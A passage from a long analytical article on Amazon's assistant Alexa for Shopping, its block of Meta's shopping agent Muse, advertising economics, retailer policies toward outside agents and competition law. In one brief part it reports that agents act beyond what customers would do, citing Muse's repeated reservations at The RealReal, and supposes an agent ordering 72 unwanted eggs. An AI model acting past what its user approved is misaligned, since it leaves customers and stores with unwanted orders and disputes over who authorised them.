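The users' average is 3/4 × $90 + 1/4 × $30 = $75, and the non-users' average is 1/3 × $90 + 2/3 × $30 = $50. Users spend 50% more per order even though the assistant has had no effect on spending, which statisticians call a selection effect.

A small change in who uses the assistant could also explain why the gap grew from 40% in July to 50% in October. If two-thirds of users' orders in July had been large, their average would have been $70, which is 40% above $50. An increase to three-quarters would have raised the average to $75, which is 50% above $50.

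Shoppers appear to use the assistant selectively. Similarweb found that they use Rufus disproportionately for tools and electronics, which often cost more than household basics. *From Scroll to Sold* (Simpson, 2026) reports on Sensor Tower's tracking of 60,000 American Amazon shoppers over the 2025–2026 sales season. Those who interacted with Rufus were 2.74 times as likely to buy, but during Amazon's spring sale even heavy users temporarily stopped using it and browsed for bargains. Simpson concludes that Rufus reveals demand rather than creating it.

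The data don't fully support this conclusion. Rufus may help shoppers decide to buy, but shoppers who are already ready to buy may also turn to Rufus, and tracking their behavior can't fully separate the two explanations. In a post about Black Friday, Sensor Tower was more cautious, writing that "the jury is still out" on how much of Rufus's apparent contribution was only correlation.

Customers can also spend more per order without spending more in total. Three orders of $50 and two orders of $75 both come to $150. The assistant makes it easy to add several regular purchases to a basket at once, so some customers may be combining orders. That could save Amazon money on delivery, but it would not increase sales.

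Amazon could settle the question with an experiment. It would hide the assistant from a large random group of customers for six months and compare their total spending with that of a similar group who could see it. It would have to count everyone in both groups, because comparing only the people who chose to use the assistant would reintroduce the selection effect. If the customers who could see the assistant spent an average of $20 more, and 40% of them used it, then it added an average of $50 per user ($20 ÷ 0.4).

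Amazon could easily run such a test, since it often releases features to some customers before others, and it may already have done so. Until it publishes the results, nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the 50% figure the assistant causes and how much reflects who uses Alexa for Shopping and when.

### Amazon's earlier claims of extra sales

Amazon made a stronger claim in October 2025, when Jassy said that Rufus would generate more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales Amazon would not otherwise have made. Amazon raised the figure to nearly $12 billion in its results for the end of that year.

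Smith, who covered the 2025 call for Fortune, describes part of the method. Amazon uses a measure it calls "downstream impact", which tracks purchases that follow from a conversation with Rufus up to seven days later, because people often ask about a product and think it over before buying.

The seven-day window allows for delayed purchases, but it doesn't show whether Rufus caused them. A customer who asks Rufus about drills on Monday and buys one on Thursday falls within the window even if she had already made up her mind. To call the sale incremental, Amazon has to estimate what she would have done without Rufus, and Smith doesn't report how. PPC Land warns that the calculation involves assumptions about customers' behaviour. Amazon may have good experiments to support those assumptions, but it hasn't shown them.

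Even if accurate, the claimed $12 billion is modest. It equals about $40 a year for each of the 300 million people who used Rufus in 2025, and about 2% of the $588 billion in sales that Amazon reported outside its cloud business.

It also suggests that most of the 50% gap is selection. In the example above, users spent $25 more per order. If the assistant caused all of that, two orders a year would exceed $40, and many Amazon customers order far more often. This is only a rough check, because the $25 is invented and the figures come from different years. But if the assistant caused the whole gap, the two claims would fit only if customers ordered very rarely or their orders were much smaller.

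Amazon's internal profit projection was smaller still. Smith cites a Business Insider report on planning documents, which projected that Rufus would indirectly add over $700 million to operating profit in 2025, partly through advertising in its answers.

### What Amazon knows and what an outside agent can learn

Jassy expects Alexa for Shopping to win because of the information it has. A shopper can give any agent her address and card, so the order history matters most, and Amazon's records include more than receipts. For example, Alexa for Shopping can look for deals based on the products a customer has browsed. If she looked at the same tent four times without buying it, that is a useful clue to what she wants, but it won't appear in her emailed receipts.

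But Amazon's records mostly cover what customers do in its own store. One of its examples of a Scheduled Action is an instruction to add a sunscreen to the basket if the price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the last two months. If she bought the same sunscreen at a pharmacy last week, Amazon would normally have no way of knowing, and would still add a bottle to her basket when the price dropped. An agent with access to her email could notice the receipt, if the pharmacy had emailed one.

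A horizontal agent also has access to information about why people buy things. In another of Amazon's examples, a customer tells Alexa that her nephew turns five on 29 July and later gets suggestions for presents. Herrera reports that Muse can connect to calendars and email, so it might find the birthday without being told, as well as a message from the boy's mother saying that he already has too many action figures.

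Amazon seems to recognize that order history isn't enough. It connected the shopping assistant to Alexa's memory in May, and in October Amazon (2026) introduced two new devices from Bee, its brand of AI gadgets that turn conversations into summaries and reminders. Customers can connect Bee to Amazon's store for personalized shopping. Amazon's assistant could therefore eventually draw on a customer's plans as well as her purchases, if she is willing to share that information with Amazon.

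The best argument for Jassy's view is that most people would find it easier to keep using a card Amazon already has than to give Meta access to their email. That argument is more about trust than data. Amazon's data advantage shrinks as people use Muse, because once Muse has ordered someone's deodorant from any store, it can have a record of the brand too. Amazon keeps its lead longer on rare purchases, such as a replacement filter for a vacuum cleaner bought there four years ago.

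So the first half of premise 3 is true but does little to support the second. Alexa for Shopping will probably be the main agent at Amazon, but the better reasons to expect this are that it is built into the app, customers don't have to set it up, and Amazon blocks competing agents.

### Whether the assistant would recommend a cheaper rival

An agent's knowledge of a customer helps her only if the agent uses it on her behalf. Suppose Amazon sells a toaster for $40 and another store sells the same one for $34, delivery included. An agent working only for the customer would send her to the other store, and Amazon would lose the sale.

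Alexa for Shopping shows products from other stores through a feature called Shop Direct, but Amazon describes these as "additional products not currently sold on Amazon". That would exclude the $34 toaster, because Amazon already sells it. The assistant's shopping guides compare prices "across Amazon and the web", so a customer might still learn about the cheaper offer there. A simple test would be to find 100 products that cost less elsewhere, ask the assistant for the best price on each, and count how often it names the other store.

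The problem would come up less often if Amazon usually had the lowest price. Amazon cites a study by Profitero, a retail data company, that found Amazon's online prices were 14% lower on average than those of other major American retailers. Many products could still cost less elsewhere, and shoppers most need independent advice about those products.

Outside agents have conflicts of interest too. If Meta earns a fee on purchases, it has a reason to favour stores that pay one. But Meta doesn't have a store like Amazon's to protect, so it has less reason to hide a cheaper toaster on another site.

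Amazon has less reason to protect any particular seller within its own store, since it earns money whichever product the customer picks. In *Is Rufus undermining Amazon sellers?*, a post on Amazon's forum, the merchant Seller_sFmjpoQ8knrS0 complained that Rufus offered shoppers alternatives after they had put the merchant's product in the basket. The merchant was paying thousands of dollars a month for advertising to get it there. A shopper might welcome the suggestion, but Amazon (2026) told investors in April that it had also introduced sponsored prompts into the assistant.

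### Buy for Me and other companies' stores

Buy for Me, which acts as an outside agent in other companies' stores, is the part of the assistant that most resembles Muse. A customer taps a button on an eligible Shop Direct product, and Amazon completes the purchase on the merchant's website using the address and payment details saved in her Amazon account. By February 2026, Amazon could buy tens of millions of items from other stores.

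A merchant may gain a sale from this, perhaps to someone who had never heard of it. But the customer can buy without browsing the merchant's site, so the merchant loses the chance to show her a matching product or persuade her to join its mailing list. If Amazon displays an old price or the wrong size, the merchant may also have to deal with an unhappy customer. Amazon makes much the same objections to outside agents in its own store.

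Amazon wants agents such as Muse to operate openly and to stay out of stores that decline them. In its posts about Alexa for Shopping, Amazon explains what customers must do to use Buy for Me, but not whether merchants must agree first or whether the agent identifies itself on their sites. If Amazon asks merchants before it shops at their stores, it meets at least the standard it sets for Meta, but its complaint that Meta never told it about Muse is much less credible if it lists their products first and leaves them to object.

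Buy for Me is also hard to reconcile with Jassy's claim that agents are no more convenient than going to a retailer directly. Amazon built it for customers who would rather not do that, and it works across many stores. If customers like it, that is evidence of demand for the kind of agent Jassy was playing down.

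## What outside agents could do to Amazon's advertising, and how analysts reacted

Jassy's fourth premise is that outside agents did not cause the weak growth in Amazon's third-quarter advertising revenue. He was almost certainly right, because agents bought far too little to have that effect. Whether they will hurt advertising in later years depends on what sellers are paying for when they advertise in a store.

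### How a sponsored listing earns money

Sellers bid on the search terms where they want their sponsored listings to appear, and generally pay only when a shopper clicks. If a seller makes $15 on a coffee grinder before advertising costs, and one click in ten leads to a sale, each click is worth $1.50 on average. The seller can profitably bid anything below that.

The top position is valuable because people rarely read all the results. An agent can read 50 listings almost as easily as five, so a seller has less reason to pay to be listed first.

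An agent could also make each click less valuable. If it opens 20 listings to compare them and buys one grinder, only one click in 20 leads to a sale, and a click is worth 75 cents. Amazon might earn more at first from the extra clicks, but sellers would notice and lower their bids. Amazon could avoid this by not charging for agents' clicks. To do that, it would have to know which visitors were agents, so it has a commercial reason to want them identified.

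Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, thinks bots are "more consistent and rational" than people, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). This is probably true of impulse purchases, since few people would tell an agent to buy whatever looks tempting at the checkout. But agents also seem easier to steer with manipulative page designs, so sellers may find ways to influence them without paying Amazon for placement.

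Amazon has a lot to lose because, as Marketplace points out, retailers make much bigger margins on advertising than on goods. Amazon reported a combined third-quarter operating income of $10.3 billion for its two retail segments, North America and International. Those segments include advertising, which brought in $19.6 billion in revenue. Unless advertising's costs were about half its revenue or more, the rest of the two segments lost money.

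### Whether sellers would pay to reach agents instead

Sellers will still want customers, so they may spend their advertising money differently. Katherine Black, a retail consultant at Kearney, told Marketplace that advertising to agents might become "more like a bidding system". Sellers would bid to have an agent consider their products, or compete to offer it the lowest price.

Amazon might not receive any of this money. If sellers compete on price, the shopper keeps the savings. If they pay to be considered, the company that runs the agent is in the best position to collect the payments, although Muse currently carries no advertising. Amazon would benefit only if it ran the bidding itself or charged the agent's maker for access.

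Brands may also spend more on describing their products. Sostav.ru's *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов* (2026) predicts that they will pay more attention to prices and structured specifications, which software can match to a shopper's request, and less to visual appeal. A grinder manufacturer might sell more through an agent by listing the grinder's capacity and noise level than by buying an advertisement.

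Amazon also sells advertising inside its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the form of sponsored prompts. These ads could replace some of the income Amazon loses when customers ask the assistant instead of scrolling through results. A short answer has less room for advertising than a page of listings, but each placement might sell for more because the customer has just described what she wants. Sostav.ru reports that Walmart is testing advertisements in its assistant, Sparky.

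But ads in Alexa don't help Amazon when a customer uses Muse. They could even push customers toward outside agents, since a customer who suspects that Alexa's suggestions are paid for has a reason to ask one.

### The third-quarter results

Amazon's advertising revenue rose 11% from a year earlier to $19.64 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses* (Sunil, 2026) cites LSEG data showing that this was the slowest growth in nearly four years. It was also below analysts' forecasts.

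Rijo reports that Amazon blamed "timing anomalies primarily related to Prime Day (and a couple other timing factors)". His figures show that the change was abrupt.

| Quarter | Advertising revenue | Growth in a year, excluding currency effects |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $15.69 billion | 22% |
| Q3 2025 | $17.70 billion | 22% |
| Q4 2025 | $21.32 billion | 22% |
| Q1 2026 | $17.24 billion | 22% |
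| Q2 2026 | $19.81 billion | 26% |
| Q3 2026 | $19.64 billion | 12% |

Prime Day ran from 23 to 26 June in 2026 instead of mid-July, according to Modern Retail (2026). The third quarter of 2026 therefore had almost no Prime Day advertising, but Amazon was comparing it with a quarter that had plenty. In July, before there was a weak third quarter to explain, Emarketer analyst Sky Canaves credited the move with "a substantial bump in ad revenues" in the second quarter, as Retail Dive (2026) reported.

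Adding the two quarters together removes most of the effect of Prime Day's move, because the event fell within those six months in both years. Growth of 26% on $15.69 billion and 12% on $17.70 billion comes to 18.6% overall. The move therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the drop from 22% to 12%. The rest looks like a real slowdown, or perhaps the effect of the other timing factors.

Amazon's own estimate is more favourable. According to 鲍, the company told analysts that Prime Day and the other factors took about 8.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth, which implies underlying growth of 20.5%. But if Prime Day were responsible for all 8.5 points, about $1.5 billion of advertising would have moved into the second quarter, which would otherwise have grown by about 16%, not 26%. The slowdown would then have begun in the spring, months before Meta released Muse.

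Prime Day is a weaker explanation for why Amazon missed analysts' forecasts, because analysts had known about the new date since the summer. However, they didn't know how much advertising revenue would move with it. PPC Land (2026) noted in July that Amazon had not quantified the event's contribution. Some of the miss may therefore come from analysts misjudging Prime Day's effect.

Agents can account for very little of it. Amazon's advertising revenue was 12.6% of its sales outside AWS, and an even smaller share of what shoppers spend in the store. The highest estimate of purchases through Muse in its first 43 days was $1 billion. If all of those purchases would otherwise have been made on Amazon, the company lost at most $126 million in advertising revenue, or 0.7 points of growth. Doubling this to allow for other companies' agents gives 1.4 points. That figure still includes purchases made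 after the quarter ended, since nearly half of the 43 days fell after that date.

This calculation leaves out people who ask ChatGPT which grinder to get and then buy it on Amazon themselves. They may go straight to the product without clicking any sponsored listings. People were shopping this way long before Muse. Amazon could check this by publishing how many sponsored listings customers click per order. Another possibility is that advertising was weak in general, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, also reported disappointing advertising growth that week.

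Jassy expects advertising growth to return to the high teens in the holiday quarter, according to Constantin. That would be no faster than the 18.6% growth of the previous six months, so the forecast doesn't depend on a recovery. Meeting the forecast wouldn't show that agents are harmless to advertising, because Amazon has blocked Muse since the quarter began.

### How much advertising revenue Amazon could lose

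Amazon earned $78.0 billion from advertising in the 12 months to September, by Rijo's count. The table shows how much of that revenue Amazon would lose if outside agents handled 1%, 5% or 10% of purchases and it lost all the advertising revenue on them. The last column compares the quarterly loss with the retail segments' operating income of $10.3 billion, assuming Amazon saves no costs.

| Purchases through outside agents | Loss in a year | Loss in a quarter like Q3 2026 | Share of the retail segments' operating income |
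|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion | 2% |
| 5% | $3.9 billion | $1.0 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $7.8 billion | $2.0 billion | 19% |

At 10%, the quarterly loss would slightly exceed the third quarter's $1.93 billion increase in advertising revenue. This would be painful, but the retail business would still make a profit.

These figures are probably too high. Amazon's advertising revenue includes video and display advertisements as well as sponsored listings, and the company doesn't publish the split. Someone who buys toilet paper through Muse can still see advertisements on Prime Video. Some people will also browse Amazon and click a few sponsored listings before asking an agent to buy. And if fewer people search the store, sellers may bid more to reach those who still do, since they have to spend their budgets somewhere.

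The table gives an upper limit only if agents' purchases carry about as much advertising as other purchases. They may carry more, because orders through Muse are large on average and sellers can afford to pay more for a click when the product is expensive. The table also leaves out the margin or commission that Amazon loses when an agent buys from another store. Blocking agents keeps them from skipping the advertisements on Amazon but makes them more likely to buy elsewhere.

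The loss is tiny at present. If agents' share of Amazon's purchases matched the 0.05% of online spending that Stripe's data suggest, $39 million of advertising a year would be at risk. Ten times that amount would still be only half the loss in the table's first row.

### What analysts expected

Analysts were mostly concerned with the years ahead. According to Constantin, Axios reported that Justin Post of Bank of America described Muse as a test for Amazon in a research note the week of the results. Axios published its story on 29 October, so Post probably wrote the note before Jassy spoke. His point is compatible with Jassy's account of the quarter, because a test that had just begun could hardly have affected the results.

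Morgan Stanley estimated that agents could account for 10% to 20% of American online spending by 2030, Sunil writes, citing a Reuters report of 4 November. If agents made the same share of purchases at Amazon, the company would lose $7.8 billion to $15.6 billion a year in advertising revenue at today's level.

To rise from 0.05% to 10%, agents' share would have to grow about 200-fold, or nearly fourfold every year for four years. Shopify's agent sales grew 3.3-fold in the past year, and at that rate the share would reach about 6% by the end of 2030. Growth that fast rarely lasts four years, but the starting share is probably too low because Stripe's figure misses some of agents' orders.

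EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that "AI-driven commerce" will rise from about 3% of American online sales in 2026 to 15% in 2030. The 2026 figure is 60 times the share that Stripe's data suggest, so it probably includes many purchases that people made themselves after asking an AI tool. Those shoppers may still see Amazon's advertisements, so the 15% can't be used in the loss estimate.

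Andrew Lipsman, an independent analyst, held a view closer to Jassy's. He told Marketplace in November that most shoppers aren't yet willing to let bots pay, so they use AI to find products and then make the purchase themselves. He argued that because AI helps them "build conviction", each visit to a store becomes more valuable, and advertisements reach fewer people, but those people are ready to buy.

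Adobe's finding that visitors from AI tools were more likely to buy than others supports part of Lipsman's argument. But rivals may find it hard to win over a shopper who arrives having chosen a particular grinder, and if that grinder's maker advertised to the shopper, it would be paying for a sale it was about to get anyway. The argument works best for shoppers who have decided to buy a grinder but not which one. It doesn't apply to purchases where the agent chooses the product.

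Dan Marc, chief executive of the retail advertising company Footprints AI, expects Amazon and Walmart to sign multiyear agreements with their largest advertisers to secure revenue, according to Sunil. He also expects retailers to offer bigger discounts on digital advertising. If he is right, Amazon's advertising could suffer before agents handle even 1% of purchases, because large brands can use the prospect of agents to negotiate lower prices.

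Amazon has a strong position in such negotiations because brands that want to reach people while they are shopping have few other places to advertise. The same article cites eMarketer's projection that Amazon and Walmart together have 88% of the $74.4 billion American market for advertising through retailers.

Walmart also depends on advertising, yet it allows outside agents. In August its finance chief said that advertising, membership and marketplace together produced 45% of the quarter's growth in operating income. Walmart may have decided that agents will bring it enough of Amazon's customers to make up for lost advertising revenue. Amazon has less to gain from allowing agents because many of those customers already shop with it.

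### Share prices after the block and the results

On 21 September, the first trading day after Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shares closed more than 11% higher. Deutscher takes this as a sign that investors didn't expect the ban to reduce Muse's popularity. But Intel, AMD and Arm, whose processors agents use heavily, also made double-digit gains. Investors were probably reacting to the demand for Muse, and Meta's shares might have risen further without the ban.

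Amazon's shares fell after it published its results on 29 October, but most of the fall came before Jassy said anything about agents on the earnings call, which started at 5 p.m. in New York. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reported an initial drop of 5% in after-hours trading at 4:44 p.m. *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story published at about the same time, put the drop at more than 6%.

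Investors had other reasons to sell. Amazon earned $1.89 a share, below the $1.97 analysts expected, and its forecast for operating profit in the holiday quarter was also lower than they had predicted. Over the previous 12 months, Amazon had spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, mainly because of its investment in AI. Alphabet's shares had plunged earlier that day after its results, so investors were already nervous about the cost of data centres.

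The shares were later down 7.3%. 刘 (2026), in *亚马逊财报会*, links the fall to Amazon's statement that its capital spending would rise significantly again in 2027. The disappointing advertising results probably contributed to the initial drop, and some investors may have suspected that agents had hurt those results. If so, Jassy's denial should have reassured them.

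## The terms on which Amazon and other retailers would admit outside agents

On 17 November, 19 days after the earnings call, Jassy told a Semafor conference that Amazon had never said it would exclude outside agents permanently, according to Sina. He set two conditions. Shoppers must get a good experience, which he thought agents did not yet provide, and the two companies must make a "fair exchange of value" (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). He added that Amazon was talking to all of these companies, which 新浪财经 (2026) also reported, and that each retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with agents.

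As early as January, Jassy told The Information at Davos that any partnership would need the right "value exchange" between agents and retailers. On the February earnings call, he said he wanted one "that makes sense for both parties", according to Customer Experience Dive. None of these quotations includes a price.

Modern Retail (2025) reported that in October 2025 Jassy had compared shopping agents to the early days of search engines. A search engine copies a store's pages and sends it visitors in return. An agent that completes a purchase sends an order but no visitor, so Amazon can't simply reuse that arrangement.

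### The talks between Amazon and Meta

By 25 November, Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss letting Muse into Amazon's store, according to Herrera's unnamed sources. The two main issues were search results and advertising. The companies also had to work out how Muse would connect to Amazon, and both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal. Herrera's sources didn't know whether there would be one, and both companies declined to comment.

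Amazon's reasons for the block in September, which Bishop summarized as security, privacy and transparency, did not include advertising. This supports the suspicion that Amazon's motives were partly commercial, but security may have been easier to settle, or the companies may be dealing with it as part of how Muse connects.

When someone asks Muse for toilet paper, either Muse ranks Amazon's products or Amazon ranks them and Muse passes the list on. Amazon can include sponsored listings if it does the ranking, but Muse can ignore them if it ranks the products itself. According to Herrera, Amazon's executives also worry about the quality of the results Muse would show. Amazon could address both the advertising and quality concerns by insisting on doing the ranking.

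Under one arrangement, Muse would pass the request to Alexa for Shopping, which would choose a product and send back an offer. This would be compatible with Jassy's prediction to the Semafor audience that people will mainly use agents that work with the retailers they already like. Walmart already does something similar by running its assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Amazon also has a precedent in the plugin it announced three days after blocking Muse, which lets merchants use its Seller Assistant inside Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*).

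The shopper would lose some independence under this arrangement, because Amazon would decide which of its products Muse could show. But Muse could still compare Amazon's offer with one from Walmart, which Amazon has less reason to let Alexa for Shopping do.

Meta seems to be in more of a hurry than Amazon. In October, Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta wanted to create a large network of Muses "as quickly as possible", and shopping is Muse's most common use. Amazon can wait as long as most of its customers keep shopping for themselves.

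### What a fair exchange of value could include

Two days after the block, Bishop (2026) asked in *Amazon's fight with Meta* how money would change hands. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Term | Who would pay or provide it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on each sale | The store or the shopper pays the agent's maker | Zuckerberg expects Meta to earn one |
| Fee for access | The agent's maker pays the store | A possibility, but not an issue that Herrera reports |
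| Advertising | The agent's maker shows listings that sellers pay the store for | Amazon and Meta are negotiating over advertising |
| Data | The store provides prices, delivery dates and order history, and the agent's maker may share what customers asked for | Jassy has complained that agents lack shopping history |
| Wrong orders and fraud | Whichever company accepts responsibility covers the loss | An unsettled question for retailers, according to Sina |

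PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) cites a survey by PYMNTS's research arm in which 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. Amazon usually collects commissions from sellers, but through its Associates programme it also pays them to websites that send it buyers. It could pay Meta in much the same way, although a person who uses Muse may not see the Amazon advertisements that a person arriving from a website would.

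A fee for access would compensate Amazon for lost advertising revenue. Meta would then have to recover the money from users or other stores, or accept a loss on Amazon orders. It might do the latter if access to Amazon brought Muse many more users.

Showing sponsored listings in Muse would cost Meta less, but it would change the product, because part of Muse's appeal is that sellers can't pay for the top position. Meta could label the listings and let Muse rank them below better products, but sellers would then pay less for them.

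Customer Experience Dive reports that experts warn data could be another point of contention. Amazon would lose little by supplying correct prices and delivery dates, but it would be more reluctant to share order history, one of Alexa for Shopping's main advantages. In return, Amazon might ask for what the customer told Muse. A store would learn more from a request for "a quiet coffee grinder, because the baby sleeps next door" than from a click on a grinder, but the customer may not want Meta to pass it on.

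Agreeing on who is responsible for mistakes matters most when the store has done nothing wrong. If Muse orders 72 eggs that nobody wanted and Amazon delivers them, Amazon has filled the order correctly. The companies could agree that Meta pays for errors by its agent and Amazon for errors in its listings. They would need a record of what the customer asked for and what she approved, because otherwise each company could blame the other or the customer.

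### What other retailers ask for

Walmart announced its policy on 21 October. Customers will be able to create an "Agent Profile", a separate profile for an agent within their own account. They can require approval for each purchase or let the agent buy within a limit they choose (James, 2026, *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*). Walmart is also building an "Agent Gateway" and has updated its terms for agents.

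PYMNTS reports that the available spending limits are $50, $100 and $200, and that agents never see the customer's card details. If the limit applies to each order, the $200 limit would cover most of the agent purchases that Forter recorded. The limits won't save Muse's users much effort at first, though, because Meta requires them to approve every purchase.

A separate Agent Profile could also address Amazon's privacy objection to Muse, depending on what Walmart lets the profile show. For example, Walmart could let the agent see past grocery orders but not the rest of the account.

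Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, said Angie Brown, its chief information officer. The company is in talks with Meta about how Muse should do this. Home Depot shares Amazon's complaint that a store can't tell when Muse is visiting, but Amazon's terms don't guarantee access to an agent that identifies itself.

Another problem for businesses is that an agent does things on a customer's behalf that the customer would not do, as Manic (2026) describes in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*. Muse's repeated reservations at The RealReal are an example. A store that knows it is dealing with an agent can limit such behaviour without suspecting every customer.

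Shopify has gone furthest in welcoming Muse, though its merchants also have a say. It has little reason to refuse, because it sells software and payment services to merchants and generally earns more when they sell more. It also has no results page like Amazon's from which an agent could divert shoppers.

Best Buy, another of Muse's partners, sells televisions and laptops. These products suit agents because comparing them takes a long time, but agents made many mistakes with them in Visa's test. Best Buy therefore has a particular interest in who pays for returns.

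### Why a store with fewer visitors has more to gain

Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects a rough division among stores. Retailers like Amazon want to keep control of shoppers' attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to suggest extra purchases. A person buying a drill from Amazon may notice drill bits before checkout, but an agent told to buy a drill probably won't add them.

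A store with few visitors can sell less advertising. In an example with invented figures, a store earns $10 on each order after costs, plus $8 in advertising if the customer does her own shopping. If she orders through Muse, the store earns no advertising revenue and pays Meta a $2 fee, so it keeps $8 instead of $18.

Suppose Muse's users would place 100 orders at the store if it admitted the agent. If it refuses, some of those people will buy from the store themselves, and the others will buy elsewhere.

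| | Orders it would get anyway | Earnings if it refuses Muse | Earnings if it admits Muse | Gain from admitting Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store with few regular customers | 20 | $360 | $800 | $440 |
| Store with many regular customers | 80 | $1,440 | $800 | −$640 |

Both stores pay the same fee and lose the same advertising revenue on each order, but the smaller store gains because most of Muse's orders are new business for it. Most of the larger store's Muse orders replace orders it would have received anyway, and each is worth $8 to the store instead of $18. A store breaks even when it would have received about 44 of every 100 Muse orders anyway.

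The example also suggests why advertising is important in Amazon's talks with Meta. If Meta dropped its fee, the larger store would earn $1,000 by admitting Muse, which is still less than $1,440. If Meta also showed listings worth $6 an order, the store would earn $1,600, making it more profitable to admit Muse.

Amazon's position could weaken as more people use agents. Today, most customers who see the popup can easily finish the purchase themselves, but after a year of buying from Walmart through Muse, some may not bother. Once the number who return to finish the purchase falls below the break-even point, refusing agents costs the store money. Amazon could measure this by comparing customers' spending before and after it turned their agents away, preferably against similar customers who didn't use one.

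Walmart fits this pattern less neatly because it also has many visitors and a large advertising business. But it has fewer online customers to lose than Amazon and more to gain, and Agent Profiles bring the customer's agent into an account that Walmart controls.

### Shared standards for purchases by agents

Without shared standards, an agent would need a different connection for every store. OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in September 2025. The protocol sets out how an agent sends an order and payment to a merchant's systems. In January 2026, Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers. Google's protocol covers more of the process, from finding a product to help after the sale.

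Other standards deal with identity and consent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses digital signatures. The agent's maker signs the agent's requests with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the store uses to check who sent them. A signature is much harder to fake than a name in a user agent string.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what the shopper authorized. If the shopper disputed an order of 72 eggs, the record could show whether the shopper approved the eggs or the agent added them afterwards.

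These standards specify how agents and stores exchange information, but each store still chooses which agents it accepts. Amazon could adopt all the standards and still refuse Muse. But the standards would make it harder for Amazon to argue that it can't tell who is visiting or whether the customer has agreed.

The standards also depend on stores providing product data that agents can read, which only 15% of merchants have ready, according to PYMNTS. A store that accepts signed requests can still lose a sale if the agent can't find out whether a television has Dolby Vision.

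### Whether the store should decide

Jassy's view that each retailer should decide whether to admit outside agents is reasonable for most stores. A small shop, for example, may not have the staff to handle thousands of automated visits. If one shop refuses an agent, its customers can easily go to another.

But Amazon doesn't seem to have applied this principle consistently to its own agent. Modern Retail (2026) reported that some retailers whose products appeared in Buy for Me said they had never opted in. If they are right, Amazon made the first decision for them, and its complaint that Meta gave no notice of Muse's visits is much weaker.

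Amazon also has a financial interest in other retailers choosing their own agents over Muse, because those retailers are possible customers. Amazon licenses the technology behind Alexa for Shopping to other retailers, as EMARKETER's *Amazon opens Agentic Shopping Assistant to outside retailers* explains. Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, was the first to go live, and Amazon says a retailer can set up the assistant within 60 days.

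Customers have a more basic objection, that they should be able to choose their own agent. They pay for the goods and often for Prime, and they can't take their membership or years of order history to another store. The block also hurts some customers more than others. For example, a blind customer who struggles with pages of listings may rely on an agent for shopping that would take someone else two minutes.

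US competition law gives this objection only limited support. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court has recognized that a private company may generally choose whom it deals with. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had stopped offering a joint ticket with a smaller rival. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it described that case as near the outer limit of liability and stressed that the ski company had ended a voluntary, presumably profitable arrangement. Amazon had no such arrangement with Meta, so a claim based on *Aspen Skiing* would be difficult.

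A better argument would treat the block as part of a wider pattern. The Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in 2023 for illegally maintaining monopoly power, alleging, among other things, that it had filled its search results with paid advertisements that made shopping there worse. Amazon denies breaking the law. If the allegation is right, an agent that skips the advertisements lets customers avoid the problem, and blocking the agent removes that option. Meta or a regulator would still have to prove that Amazon has monopoly power and that the block harms competition. The growth of Muse at other stores would help Amazon's defence.

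Article 6(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give users, and any company they authorize, continuous access to the data those users generate. An agent could use this access to learn which deodorant a customer normally buys, but Article 6(9) doesn't require Amazon to accept an order from the agent.

Amazon says it applies the same policy to every outside agent and that the restrictions keep shopping secure and trustworthy, according to Sina. The first point addresses Meta's complaint that Amazon has singled it out, but not the complaint that Alexa for Shopping faces no competition inside the store. The security argument is less persuasive now that Walmart and Home Depot have proposed narrower rules for some of the same risks.

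Home Depot's approach would be a sensible compromise for Amazon too. Amazon could set conditions on identity, security and behaviour, and admit any agent that met them. Customers could choose among those agents, and Amazon could still remove one that misbehaved. But Amazon would lose some advertising revenue and get nothing in return, so it is unlikely to adopt such a rule voluntarily unless refusing agents starts to cost it more than admitting them would.
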